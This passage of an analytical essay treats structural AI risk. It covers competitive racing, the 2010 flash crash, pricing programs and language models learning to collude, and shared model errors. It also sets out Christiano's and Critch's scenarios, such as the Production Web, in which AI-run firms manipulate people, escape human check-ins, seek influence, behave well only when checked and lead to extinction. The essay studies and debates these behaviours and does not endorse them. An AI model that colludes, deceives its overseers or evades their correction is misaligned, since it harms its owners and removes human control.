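AI companies have also moved toward greater caution. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and within nine hours Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had endorsed the idea. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) also reports that Altman ruled out a stock market listing that year because OpenAI had too much safety work to do. At that point the executives had only voiced their agreement, and David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

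Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November so that safety and security measures could catch up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the race argument, in which competition never allows a company to wait. It counts less against Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a developer with a comfortable lead takes more precautions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise distinguishes a frontrunner, who may pause from a position of strength, from a laggard, who is tempted to cut corners to catch up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described Anthropic in September as winning the commercial race, and a pause by a company in third place would be more surprising. Holding back a release is also a smaller sacrifice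 than stopping development, which Amodei still considers infeasible and undesirable.

### When firms compete on safety

Amodei's more general objection to the race argument is that companies can compete to be safer. Amodei (2026) calls this a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and says it works partly through hiring. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such messages, those companies "almost without fail" take more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes exert similar pressure, and rivals can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

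This account comes from a chief executive whose company benefits from it, but the mechanism is plausible. How far it reaches depends on whether recruits and customers can tell which company is safer and whether they care about the particular risk. Amodei's own proposal to give outside evaluators employee-like access is an attempt to make the comparison possible. A business customer will pay for a model that doesn't delete its files, but has much less reason to pay for a small reduction in the risk of a global catastrophe, because most of the benefit would go to other people. El and Zou make the same point about deceptive advertising, whose harms usually fall on the public.

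Delayed losses weaken a company's incentive to develop safely, even when the company bears the risk itself. In the race game used in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), unsafe development earns more in every round. Each unsafe choice also raises the chance that the company loses everything it has earned, but that loss can come only at the end of the game.

Anthropic's policy also commits the company to a "significant effort" to match a competitor's better safeguard only if doing so costs Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor. Even then, the policy doesn't commit it to delaying a model. Amodei adds that a race to the top works best when the most responsible company leads, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. He grants that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real", and two of the three steps in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, need coordination between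 companies or governments. He also says democracies should slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. Karpf answers that an industry in an outright race for customers and investors shouldn't be left to regulate itself.

Competition on safety can at best raise other companies to the leader's standard, which may still be too low. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that Anthropic looks good if its methods can solve the technical problems, but that the outlook is grim for everyone if the problems are much harder.

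### Causing the harm or making another failure likelier

Competition can cause harm directly. El and Zou measured one example, in which sellers train their models on whatever persuades buyers and the models begin to invent product details. This can happen without any AI system having a goal of its own, because the buyers' choices determine which behaviour is reinforced. The pressure on firms to replace their workers with AI because their rivals have done so works in a similar way. However, the harm that El and Zou measured is far less severe than an existential catastrophe.

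A race can also make some other failure more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing leaves less time for alignment research, diverts money and attention from it, and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety. Officials who fear falling behind might accept a greater than 10% risk of losing control. In this case, an AI system that nobody controls causes the harm, and the race only explains why its developers hadn't made it safe. Armstrong and colleagues' model fits either kind of harm because it treats a disaster only as a probability, but they expected one because the first powerful AI might not have values compatible with human ones.

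Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a takeover by a misaligned, goal-directed system is 10% in a race and would be 4% if developers took their time. All of this risk depends on the misaligned system, so none of it is structural even in the weak sense. But ending the race would remove six of the ten percentage points, so someone who defines structural risk as risk that a change in incentives could prevent might call most of it structural.

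## Harm from interactions among automated systems

Automated systems can cause harm together even when each one works as its maker intended. In 2011, two sellers' simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until a biology textbook was listed at $24 million (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, 2025).

Simple rules can produce this result. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that seller A always charges 1% less than seller B, and seller B always charges 25% more than seller A. Each round of adjustments raises both prices by about 24%, so a $50 book passes $24 million after a little over 60 rounds. Either rule would be harmless against a competitor with a fixed price, so testing one program alone would not reveal the problem.

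The textbook is an example of feedback, in which systems react to one another before anyone steps in. Systems can also learn to cooperate where their owners are supposed to compete, or share a flaw that makes many of them fail at once.

### Tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed an influential theory of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984), prompted by the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He thought serious accidents were almost bound to happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, the parts affect one another in ways that operators don't foresee. *Tight coupling* means that steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack to absorb a mistake.

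A university is complex but loosely coupled, so it can keep running for weeks with a faulty timetable. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so a small fault can spread before anyone understands it. Automation often tightens coupling because it removes delays that used to give people time to notice problems.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

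The best-documented example is the financial "flash crash" that Critch and Russell use to illustrate diffusion of responsibility. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated it together, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces the summary of their report.

Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt on May 6, 2010. The crash that afternoon centred on the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of US shares. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company, Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Its selling program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous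 minute, whatever the price.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. They rarely hold more than a few thousand at a time, so they soon resold them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster. For example, if 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program's sales target for the next minute would be 1,800. If high-frequency traders then doubled the volume by passing contracts back and forth, the target would rise to 3,600, even though there were no new buyers.

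| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3%, and high-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the contracts they have accumulated |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
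| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price stabilises |
| 2:51 | The fund's program finishes, with prices already rising fast |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The fund had once sold a similar quantity using manual trading and programs that took account of price and time, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. This time it completed the whole sale in about 20 minutes.

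The fall spread to individual shares partly because of a safeguard. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop after a sharp price move so that staff could check what was happening. When many systems stopped at once, some shares had almost no buyers. Orders to sell at any price were then filled at placeholder bids of as little as a cent, which market makers post only because they must always quote a price. Accenture's shares fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later.

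The high-frequency programs traded as usual during the crash. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, compares the 16 most active high-frequency accounts on 6 May with the same accounts on the three previous days. The relationship between price changes and what these accounts bought and sold stayed the same during the crash. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000.

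### Disagreement over the cause

The official report attributes the crash to the fund's order, combined with the state of the market that afternoon. Regulators at first considered that the fall in the futures price might have been a result of the turmoil instead of its trigger, according to an early trade-press article, FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. In 2015 the US government accused the London trader Navinder Sarao of contributing to the crash by "spoofing", which means placing orders to move the price without intending to carry them out.

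Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, checked that accusation against the full millisecond-by-millisecond record of E-mini orders. Large sell orders far from the current price, like Sarao's, had almost no relationship to later price movements. They conclude that Sarao is highly unlikely to have caused the crash and that the official explanation fits the data.

Aldrich and colleagues are less certain about what ended the crash. Reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 had been increasingly delayed since the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system started to label these trades as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. The five-second pause had also just ended, so it may have mattered less than regulators thought. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary, and the official report doesn't identify data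 delays as the main cause of the crash.

In his statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) found "no one culprit". But the official account makes the crash a slightly awkward example of a structural failure, because Waddell & Reed alone might have prevented it by using a program that accounted for price. Still, another large order might have done the same damage later. Aldrich and colleagues allow that any of millions of actions that day could have set off the fall, which resembles Zwetsloot and Dafoe's avalanche.

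### Pricing programs that learn not to compete

Companies that want to fix prices usually have to talk to each other. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether pricing programs could do it without communicating. In the main simulation, two firms with identical costs repeatedly sell competing products. Each firm's program sets its price, choosing from 15 options, and remembers both firms' prices from the previous round. The programs start with no knowledge of the market.

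They use Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error. A program keeps a table with a score for every price it could charge in every situation. There are 225 possible pairs of previous prices, which makes 3,375 scores. Each score estimates the profit that a price will bring, both now and later. After each round the program updates one score:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit this round + δ × best score in the next situation)

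Here α is the speed of learning, and δ is the weight on future profit. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and the old score is 5. If the price earns a profit of 0.3 and leads to a situation whose best score is 5.2, the new score is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 5.2), or about 5.04. A price cut that provokes a price war leads to situations with low scores, so its score falls. The programs choose prices at random at first and increasingly pick the price with the highest score.

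Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions with two pricing programs for each of 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation. They measured profits on a scale from 0%, for ordinary competition, to 100%, for two firms acting as a single monopolist. Average profits were between 70% and 90%. If one program undercut its rival, the rival cut its price for a while, and then both gradually returned to high prices. Groups of three or four programs colluded less than pairs did, but still substantially.

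Calvano and colleagues tested whether the high prices were a mistake by programs that hadn't learned well. They reduced the weight on future profit (δ), which makes a price war less of a deterrent. At δ = 0.35, the extra profit fell to 16%, not much more than the 12% that could result from limiting the programs to 15 prices. Programs that couldn't punish a price cut because they had no memory of past prices also priced almost competitively.

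The main doubt about the result is how long the programs take to learn. With mid-range settings, they needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which is 97 years at one price change an hour, though they started raising prices much earlier.

German petrol stations provide evidence from a real market. Many adopted adaptive pricing software from 2017. Assad and colleagues (2020), as summarised by Hammond and colleagues, found that adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 9% in markets with competing stations, and by 28% in markets with exactly two. Higher margins alone don't prove collusion, since the software might just predict demand better. But the effect was largest where coordination should be easiest, as one would expect from collusion.

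Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two language models in a market much like Calvano and colleagues' and told each in everyday language to maximise its firm's long-term profit. The instructions didn't mention cooperation, and the models could communicate only through their prices. They quickly reached prices well above the competitive level, without needing hundreds of thousands of practice rounds.

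With one set of instructions, their profits came close to those of a monopolist. With another set, which mentioned that a lower price could increase sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. A 2026 revision of the paper found similar results with a newer model, GPT-5.2. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that models cooperated by dividing the market between them in a game where firms choose how much of several products to sell.

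Fish and colleagues note that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted generative AI pricing tools. Whether such tools collude is therefore a practical question, though their adoption doesn't show that they do.

### Is a program trained on profit goal-directed?

A Q-learning program is hard to classify under the strict sense, which rules out runtime search. In each round, the program looks up 15 scores and normally charges the price with the highest score. Because the scores are estimates of future profit, this lookup is a minimal form of comparing actions by predicted outcomes. But the program doesn't work out what its rival will do next.

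The comparison is also unnecessary once the learning is over. An engineer could replace the finished table with a list of 225 instructions, such as "if the last prices were 1.9 and 1.5, charge 1.5". Following the list would produce the same prices, including the cuts that punish a rival, without any comparison. Collusion would therefore continue without runtime search, so it meets the strict sense.

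Such a list still has a trace of a goal because training on profit shaped it, much as training on wins shapes the chess network that moves instantly. The program is more goal-directed while it is still learning. During that time it passes Kenton and colleagues' test of adapting when actions have different effects, since Calvano and colleagues' programs learned to compete when price cuts could no longer provoke punishment. The finished list would not adapt to such a change.

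Language models do reason about consequences when they set prices. When Fish and colleagues rewound their simulation and replaced a model's written reasoning with a passage that recommended avoiding price wars, the model set substantially higher prices. Collusion between these models therefore involves runtime search. It counts as harm without goal-directed AI only in the weak sense, because the models were pursuing profit as instructed.

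### When many systems share a flaw

People often guard against mistakes by asking for a second opinion. Suppose three inspectors each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, all three will miss only 1 fault in 1,000, but if they have exactly the same blind spots, all three will miss 1 in 10.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two language models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. For 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had guessed. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

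Some of this agreement may come from the test questions themselves, which would make models look more alike than they are. One wrong option is often more plausible than the others, and if the official answer is itself wrong, good models will agree on the right one and be marked wrong.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. If the firms ranked people at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Part of the difference is appropriate, because every firm should reject a plainly unsuitable applicant, but a qualified applicant whom the models misjudge has few other chances of an interview.

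*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that more recent models can still share errors. The models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The vote was at some disadvantage because it included weaker models. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so the vote missed an available correct answer on about 14% of them.

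The same figure shows that the 15 models rarely all failed together. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) similarly found only 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models missed. Such cases are dangerous mainly because they are hard to notice. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that when several systems make the same mistake, their agreement looks like confirmation to an operator.

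### Which of these failures need goals

Hammond and colleagues divide the risks from interacting AI systems into three "failure modes", which depend on the systems' objectives, and seven "risk factors", which largely don't. They list the German petrol stations under collusion, which is a failure mode, and under two risk factors. They list the flash crash under two risk factors, network effects and destabilising dynamics, but under no failure mode. They count shared flaws as a network effect. They don't sort the ten types by whether they require goal-directed AI, so the last column below does this using the definitions of goal-directed AI and runtime search.

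| Type | What goes wrong | Does it need goal-directed AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Systems with the same objective get in each other's way | No, clashing habits from training are enough |
| Conflict | Systems with different objectives miss an outcome that would be better for some and worse for none | Usually, though fixed rules can also clash |
| Collusion | Systems cooperate where they should compete | No, a fixed list of prices is enough |
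| Information asymmetries | Some systems know things that others don't | Only for deliberate deception |
| Network effects | Errors spread, or many systems share a flaw | No |
| Selection pressures | Competition or training favours harmful behaviour | No |
| Destabilising dynamics | Systems react to one another in a loop | No |
| Commitment and trust | Systems can't make believable promises, or can't back out of a threat | Usually, though an automatic retaliation rule is enough |
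| Emergent agency | A group gains abilities or goals that no member has | Not in the members, but perhaps in the group |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers exploit the links between systems | No, the attacker can supply the goal |

An experiment by Hammond and colleagues shows that miscoordination between AI systems can occur with little planning. They trained one language model on American driving rules, which have cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which have them pull over to the left. In simulated traffic, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 cases, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

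Most of the ten types can therefore occur without goal-directed AI, though they may be less dangerous without it. Hammond and colleagues expect the worst effects from more autonomous and powerful agents.

### What would make an interaction failure irreversible

None of the real cases came close to an existential catastrophe. The harm from collusion is limited because firms gain nothing by charging more than a monopolist would, and a regulator can ban the software. In the 2010 flash crash, share prices mostly recovered within half an hour, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices that differed from earlier levels by at least 60%. A disaster would be permanent only if several of the things that limited the damage in 2010 were missing.

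One safeguard was the exchange's ability to stop all trading in the E-mini at once. During the five-second pause, traders could place and withdraw orders, but the exchange executed none of them. Firms that switched off only their own systems made matters worse by removing buyers. The circuit breakers that could have halted the whole stock market never triggered, and regulators later introduced a five-minute pause for individual shares that move 10% within five minutes. In a failure that crossed many countries and industries, there might be no central body able to stop every system, and shutting down a power grid or a hospital's computers would itself cause harm.

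Recovery also depended on buyers outside the loop, who judged the shares' value for themselves and could wait. The companies themselves were as sound at 3:00 as they had been at 2:30, so prices could recover. In a simulation by Aldrich and colleagues, the chance of another flash crash depends on the ratio of fast traders to slower ones like these. Such buyers would be even scarcer in an economy where automated firms traded mainly with one another. Shared flaws also weaken recovery, since a backup built on a similar model may fail along with the system it is meant to replace.

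The worst trades could be cancelled because they were entries in a record. A missile strike cannot be undone, which makes military systems the most plausible place for an interaction failure to become a catastrophe. Hammond and colleagues describe a study by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which language models controlled eight simulated countries. All five models tested showed some form of escalation, even from a neutral start and with peaceful options available. But a simulation provides little evidence of what real commanders would do with a model's advice. The models may also well have been weighing the consequences of each move, so the study supports the weak sense more than the strict one.

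Automatic retaliation would meet the strict sense because a rule that launches missiles whenever sensors report an attack involves no planning. If two hostile states each had such a rule, one false alarm could start a war before anyone had time to check the alarm. Whether that war became an existential catastrophe would depend much more on the weapons than on the software.

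## Automated firms that no longer depend on people

A police force can lower its crime figures by preventing crimes or by discouraging victims from reporting them. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a slow catastrophe that results from many such gaps between what an organisation can measure and what people want from it.

Trial and error is much more useful for persuading Bob to vote for Alice than for helping him work out whether Alice would make society better. Someone trying to persuade him can test many messages and keep the ones that work, because each attempt gives a quick and clear result. Alice's effect on society may take years to appear and cannot be quantified. Christiano sees the same contrast between raising reported life satisfaction and helping people live well, and between increasing wealth on paper and increasing real control over resources.

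Machine learning widens the gap because it makes trial and error much easier. Suppose that one in every 1,000 possible policing policies reduces complaints by frightening the people who complain, and that these policies reduce complaints the most (the numbers are invented). A police chief who tries ten policies has about a 1% chance of trying one of these, while a program that tries 5,000 has about a 99% chance. If the program finds one, it will recommend it, because it measures only complaints.

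*What failure looks like* describes several measures that stop serving their purposes. Companies pursue profit, at first by serving customers and eventually by manipulating them, capturing regulators and stealing. Investors who want to use their wealth to change the world end up with advisers who only convince them that they have. People notice the early failures and respond with better measures and new rules. But as the economy gets more complicated, they need AI to design the corrections too, and they judge that AI by something measurable. Any country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people do get richer for a while.

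In this scenario humanity loses its influence, though nobody has to die. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI* (2020) makes this point in comparing Christiano's scenarios with economists' work on delegation. People might be richer overall and still have less say over the future than AI systems do. If that loss were drastic and permanent, it could count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition.

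Simple trial and error involves no runtime search, so parts of the story could count as a pathway without goal-directed AI in the strict sense. The weak sense is harder to apply because it depends on what the owners asked for. A program that frightens complainants is doing what they asked if they asked for fewer complaints, but not if they asked for safer streets. Christiano attributes the outcome to a failure of *intent alignment*, which means building AI that tries to do what its operators want. The second part of the essay describes AI systems that seek influence for themselves and behave well only while that helps them, so it falls outside even the weak sense.

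### The Production Web

Christiano says little in his essay about how companies would come to operate without people. Critch describes how this could happen in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, through a story called the Production Web. The story has several versions, and version 1a goes as follows.

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing companies turn it into management software, which studies a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff by itself and even settle disputes.
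2. Firms that keep people in charge fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry. Some firms replace even their chief executive.
3. Mostly automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities trade more and more with one another. New manufacturers use robots to build almost anything, as long as they have materials, a site and electricity.
4. Together these firms can now operate with no input from anyone else. One of them produces engineering software that can upgrade the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace the human workers at most of these firms, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.
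5. The firms switch to digital currencies because banks slow them down, and auditors lose the paper trail. Goods are so cheap that the courts, which judge companies by their effect on consumers, see no harm to act on. Even board members can't tell whether their firm is serving people or only appeasing them.
6. People eventually agree that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival, but by then the firms' facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The firms gradually deplete or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until no one can survive.

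The fourth step matters most because it removes a company's usual reason to respond to what people want. For example, a mine could sell metal to a robot factory, which sells robots to a power company, which supplies the mine with electricity. None of the three would need human workers or customers to stay in business.

It would also be hard for people to take the work back. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating to the equivalent of 100 billion employees. People would then have no other way to get the work done, and the workforce would be powerful enough to stop them from reversing the change.

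Versions 1a, 1b and 1c all begin with software that can plan, so the Production Web as Critch tells it doesn't meet the strict sense. Whether it meets the weak sense depends on what the firms are trying to do, which is ambiguous in the story. Critch loosely describes each firm's objective as maximising production in its industry, but the true objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters that developers tuned for productive business practices early in the software boom.

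### What stays the same when the details change

Critch retells the story with different jobs disappearing first and different institutions failing.

| | Version 1a | Version 1b | Version 1c |
|---|---|---|---|
| What firms automate first | Management | Software engineering | Management |
| How the firms handle money | Digital currencies | As in 1a | Increasingly through automated banks |
| What governments do | Struggle to follow the firms without a paper trail | As in 1a | Demand detailed reports, but loosen the rules when laxer countries boom |
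| Why nobody shuts the firms down | People realise too late | As in 1a | Governments see no way to do it without civil war |
| How it ends | Human extinction | Human extinction | Human extinction |

In every version, automation increases, human control shrinks, and people eventually die out, even if engineers keep their jobs for longer than managers, or banks keep up for longer than regulators. Critch attributes this to competitive pressure to produce, which makes the story an example of an agent-agnostic process.

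Critch calls such a process robust if it continues after a disturbance, and thinks robustness usually comes from a *control loop*, something that corrects departures from the path. A thermostat, for example, turns the heating on when an open window cools the room. In the Production Web, a firm that brings back human approval for its deals takes longer to close them and loses customers to faster rivals. It then either drops the approval step or shrinks, and either way the automated share of the economy rises.

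The strength of this loop depends on how much human involvement slows a firm's growth. In an invented example, firms with human managers start with 90% of output and grow by 5% a year, while automated firms start with 10% and grow by 15%. After 40 years the automated firms produce 81% of output, even if no firm changes its policy. If the automated firms grow by 6% instead, they produce only 14% of output after 40 years. One reader of Critch's post doubted that the pressure would be so reliable, because large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may object to automation.

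A control loop can also work through people. Another story by Critch, "Flash War", is about two hostile countries. In one version, they rely on automatic retaliation, and a false alarm starts a catastrophic war. In a second version, human officers retaliate under publicly announced orders, and the war still happens because each country deters threats by making its own. A more accurate detection system would reduce the danger, but so would an agreement that made the threats unnecessary.

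Critch says that people who focus on the individual firms in the Production Web will want to give each one a strong preference for keeping humans alive and in charge, while people who focus on the process will want to reduce the pressure on all the firms. Critch thinks both are valuable, but that changing one firm at a time may be harder, much as it can be harder to talk one member of a group out of going to a restaurant than to talk the whole group out of it. As with safety testing, a firm that holds back alone loses business to its rivals.

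Agent-agnostic processes can also be useful. Critch supports a proposal for organisations to compete at regulating AI, since competition might help regulation keep up with the technology.

### Would an aligned firm abandon its shareholders?

In the post's comments, Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, objected that the story contains only ordinary misalignment. The management software doesn't pursue the goals of the people who own and use it, which would be a problem even with only one such system. But Kosoy saw two ways that having many systems could make things worse. Systems that serve different people well might still interact in ways that leave all those people worse off. Well-aligned systems might also have to compete with misaligned ones already in use, so alignment should not make a system less capable.

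Critch answered by asking Kosoy to identify a decision in the story that showed a system to be badly misaligned with its owner. Christiano, who agreed with Kosoy, argued that a firm aligned with its shareholders would also automate, join the trading network and produce as efficiently as it could, but would do so to benefit them. Competition to produce doesn't determine what firms do with the proceeds. People, for example, already work and trade to buy things they want. Christiano asked where the aim of benefiting shareholders disappears if every machine in the firm has it.

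Christiano found it even harder to explain why the automated chief executives would say nothing. He asked why one that could see the economy heading for disaster wouldn't tell its board. If the firm's purpose was to serve human shareholders, their extinction would defeat that purpose, so the firm would have good reason to seek their help in preventing it. And if air or drinking water was running out, an aligned firm could put as much effort into securing it as other firms put into building factories.

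Another commenter replied that today's firms try to raise their share price, which is different from the aim Christiano described of benefiting shareholders. A company may become more valuable by polluting the town where a shareholder lives, or by ruining a competitor that the shareholder also invests in. An AI system that raised the share price in these ways would harm the firm's owners while doing its assigned task, which fits the weak sense. The reply is much less convincing about extinction, because no shareholders would be left to value the shares.

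Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. At first, the automated chief executive meets the board regularly, and the board's corrections keep its decisions close to what the board wants. The board then notices that these meetings slow the firm down and tells the system to act without them. The system may warn that its decisions will become less reliable, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but none manages to arrange it. One reason Critch gives is that antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

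Critch therefore sees the central failure as one of bargaining. Firms can easily make deals about simple aims, such as producing more, but struggle to make them about complicated ones, such as protecting human values. Each board accepts a little less alignment to keep up with competitors, and the losses accumulate.

Christiano disagreed that such a system was nearly aligned. He considered an AI clearly misaligned if it keeps its board satisfied in the short term while moving ever further from what the board really wants, or if it behaves well only when people can check, while understanding that its actions will kill them. He argued that each system in the story knows it could do something much better for its owners but doesn't care.

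Some of this disagreement is about words, but a commenter pointed out that it also turns on a factual question, which is how much work it would take to fix the system. If a small team could fix it in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned, and the board's decision to skip the check-in explains most of the harm. If fixing it would take a large part of the effort spent training it, the firm was relying on a badly misaligned system from the start.

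### Small errors over many decisions

Critch used arithmetic to illustrate the danger of treating "nearly aligned" as "aligned". Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives almost zero, while doing the same with 1 still gives 1. The table below applies this to a system whose decisions each have a 0.9999 probability of being acceptable. Its last column adds an invented assumption that check-ins catch and correct 99% of the bad decisions.

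| Number of decisions | Chance that all are acceptable | The same, with check-ins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | 99.9999% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | About 4 in 10⁴⁴ | 37% |

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one decision does not change the chance of a mistake in the next. But errors by AI systems often have a common cause. In the extreme case, all errors come from a single flaw that has a 0.01% chance of existing and would spoil every decision. The chance that all decisions are acceptable is then 99.99%, however many there are.

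The calculation also counts one bad decision as a complete failure. A million decisions would include about 100 bad ones on average, and a company could easily survive 100 ordinary mistakes. Critch's argument implies catastrophe only if a single error is disastrous, or if the errors push in the same direction and go uncorrected. Competition could push them in the same direction, since firms would fix mistakes that lose them money faster than those that reduce people's influence.

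Christiano's position depends on errors getting corrected. A sufficiently well-aligned system might help people find its remaining faults and so become more aligned over time. Critch accepted that this was possible but doubted it would happen unless the system was already very close to perfect, and thought it might also depend on how other people's systems behave.

### What it costs to keep human values

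Critch also expects that entities that use their resources only to acquire more will outcompete those that care about things like people having good relationships with their children. Christiano thinks this would happen far too slowly to matter. He estimates that someone who saves 95% of their income while the average is 99% would lose about half their share of the world's wealth in the time it took the economy to grow 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the share of income people reinvest, they would lose a little under a third.

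The result depends heavily on that 95%. Christiano puts today's global savings rate at 25%. Under the same growth assumption, a group that saved at that rate would keep about 0.1% of its original share. People who want to keep their influence would therefore have to live on a small part of their income, which Christiano considers easy in an economy growing that fast. He thinks they could secure a rapidly rising quality of life for everyone with a small fraction of their initial resources. Taxes also move wealth from high savers to low savers. He sees more danger in war and in disputes over property, especially in space, and thinks people and their AI systems would try to prevent these by treaty.

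Critch agreed that supporting humans would take few resources in the long run, but thought that ignoring human values could give a real advantage early on. In his example, two countries have cultures that want to preserve human values. Inside one of them, a group forms that cares more about business efficiency. It makes its country more productive, but too gradually for leaders to feel they must negotiate over it, and the other country lets a similar group grow in order to keep up. The AI does what its owners want, but the owners care little whether humanity survives. This example answers Kosoy's objection better than the original story does, because the misaligned parties are people.

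Christiano asked why such groups would win. An American manufacturer that gave its know-how to Chinese competitors would do worse than one that sold it, so he saw no reason for the two countries' industries to cooperate better than the countries themselves. Critch replied that highly automated firms would negotiate faster and more creatively, so even two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. His reply explains why firms would make more deals with each other, but not why the deals would leave their owners out. The two did not agree, and Critch planned to cover the main confusions in a new post.

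### What each side has to assume

The Production Web scenario works with only slightly misaligned AI only if human check-ins slow firms down so much that the firms without them win. Boards must also be unable to agree to keep the check-ins, and governments unable to require them. The slowdown is plausible, because people would be much slower than the software they were checking. The assumption about governments is harder to accept, because it has to hold right up to extinction.

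Carl Shulman disputed that assumption in the comments. He argued that AI advisers honest enough not to hide a coming extinction would tell the leaders of the major powers that they were going to die. Only a few governments would need to agree on a deal, and they can restrain the companies in their own countries. Shulman compared their motive to the one that has kept nuclear powers from destroying each other, which is much stronger than the motive to limit climate change. He accepted that this could change if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers before anyone could stop them.

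Christiano's position also rests on demanding assumptions. AI systems must report bad news even after a board has told them to hurry, and both governments and companies must have such systems. Firms must also choose them over systems that only look good. Christiano doubts that the market will ensure this, since customers will often be reasonably happy with a misaligned system that performs well in audits and pleases the board. He therefore claims only that the Production Web won't happen if intent alignment works.

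Christiano and Kosoy have the better argument about the ending of the story as written. Critch explains well why a board would stop supervising its software, but not why every firm would then stay silent while its owners ran out of water. The story works better as an account of how competition leads companies to deploy AI they don't fully control. Rohin Shah thought the story depended on failures of both coordination and intent alignment, and would stop being plausible if people largely fixed either one, and Critch agreed. The extinction in the Production Web therefore isn't evidence for a purely structural risk, although changing incentives might prevent it.

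In a 2024 essay, *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch describes a similar process, which he calls "industrial dehumanization". Industries automate one after another until they can sustain an economy without humans, and humanity dies from pollution, depleted resources, war or a combination of these. Critch now distinguishes cases in which people lose control of AI from cases driven by "successionism", the view that AI should take humanity's place. Successionist owners would not object to that outcome, which is a simpler explanation for why a firm aligned with them would not raise objections on their behalf.

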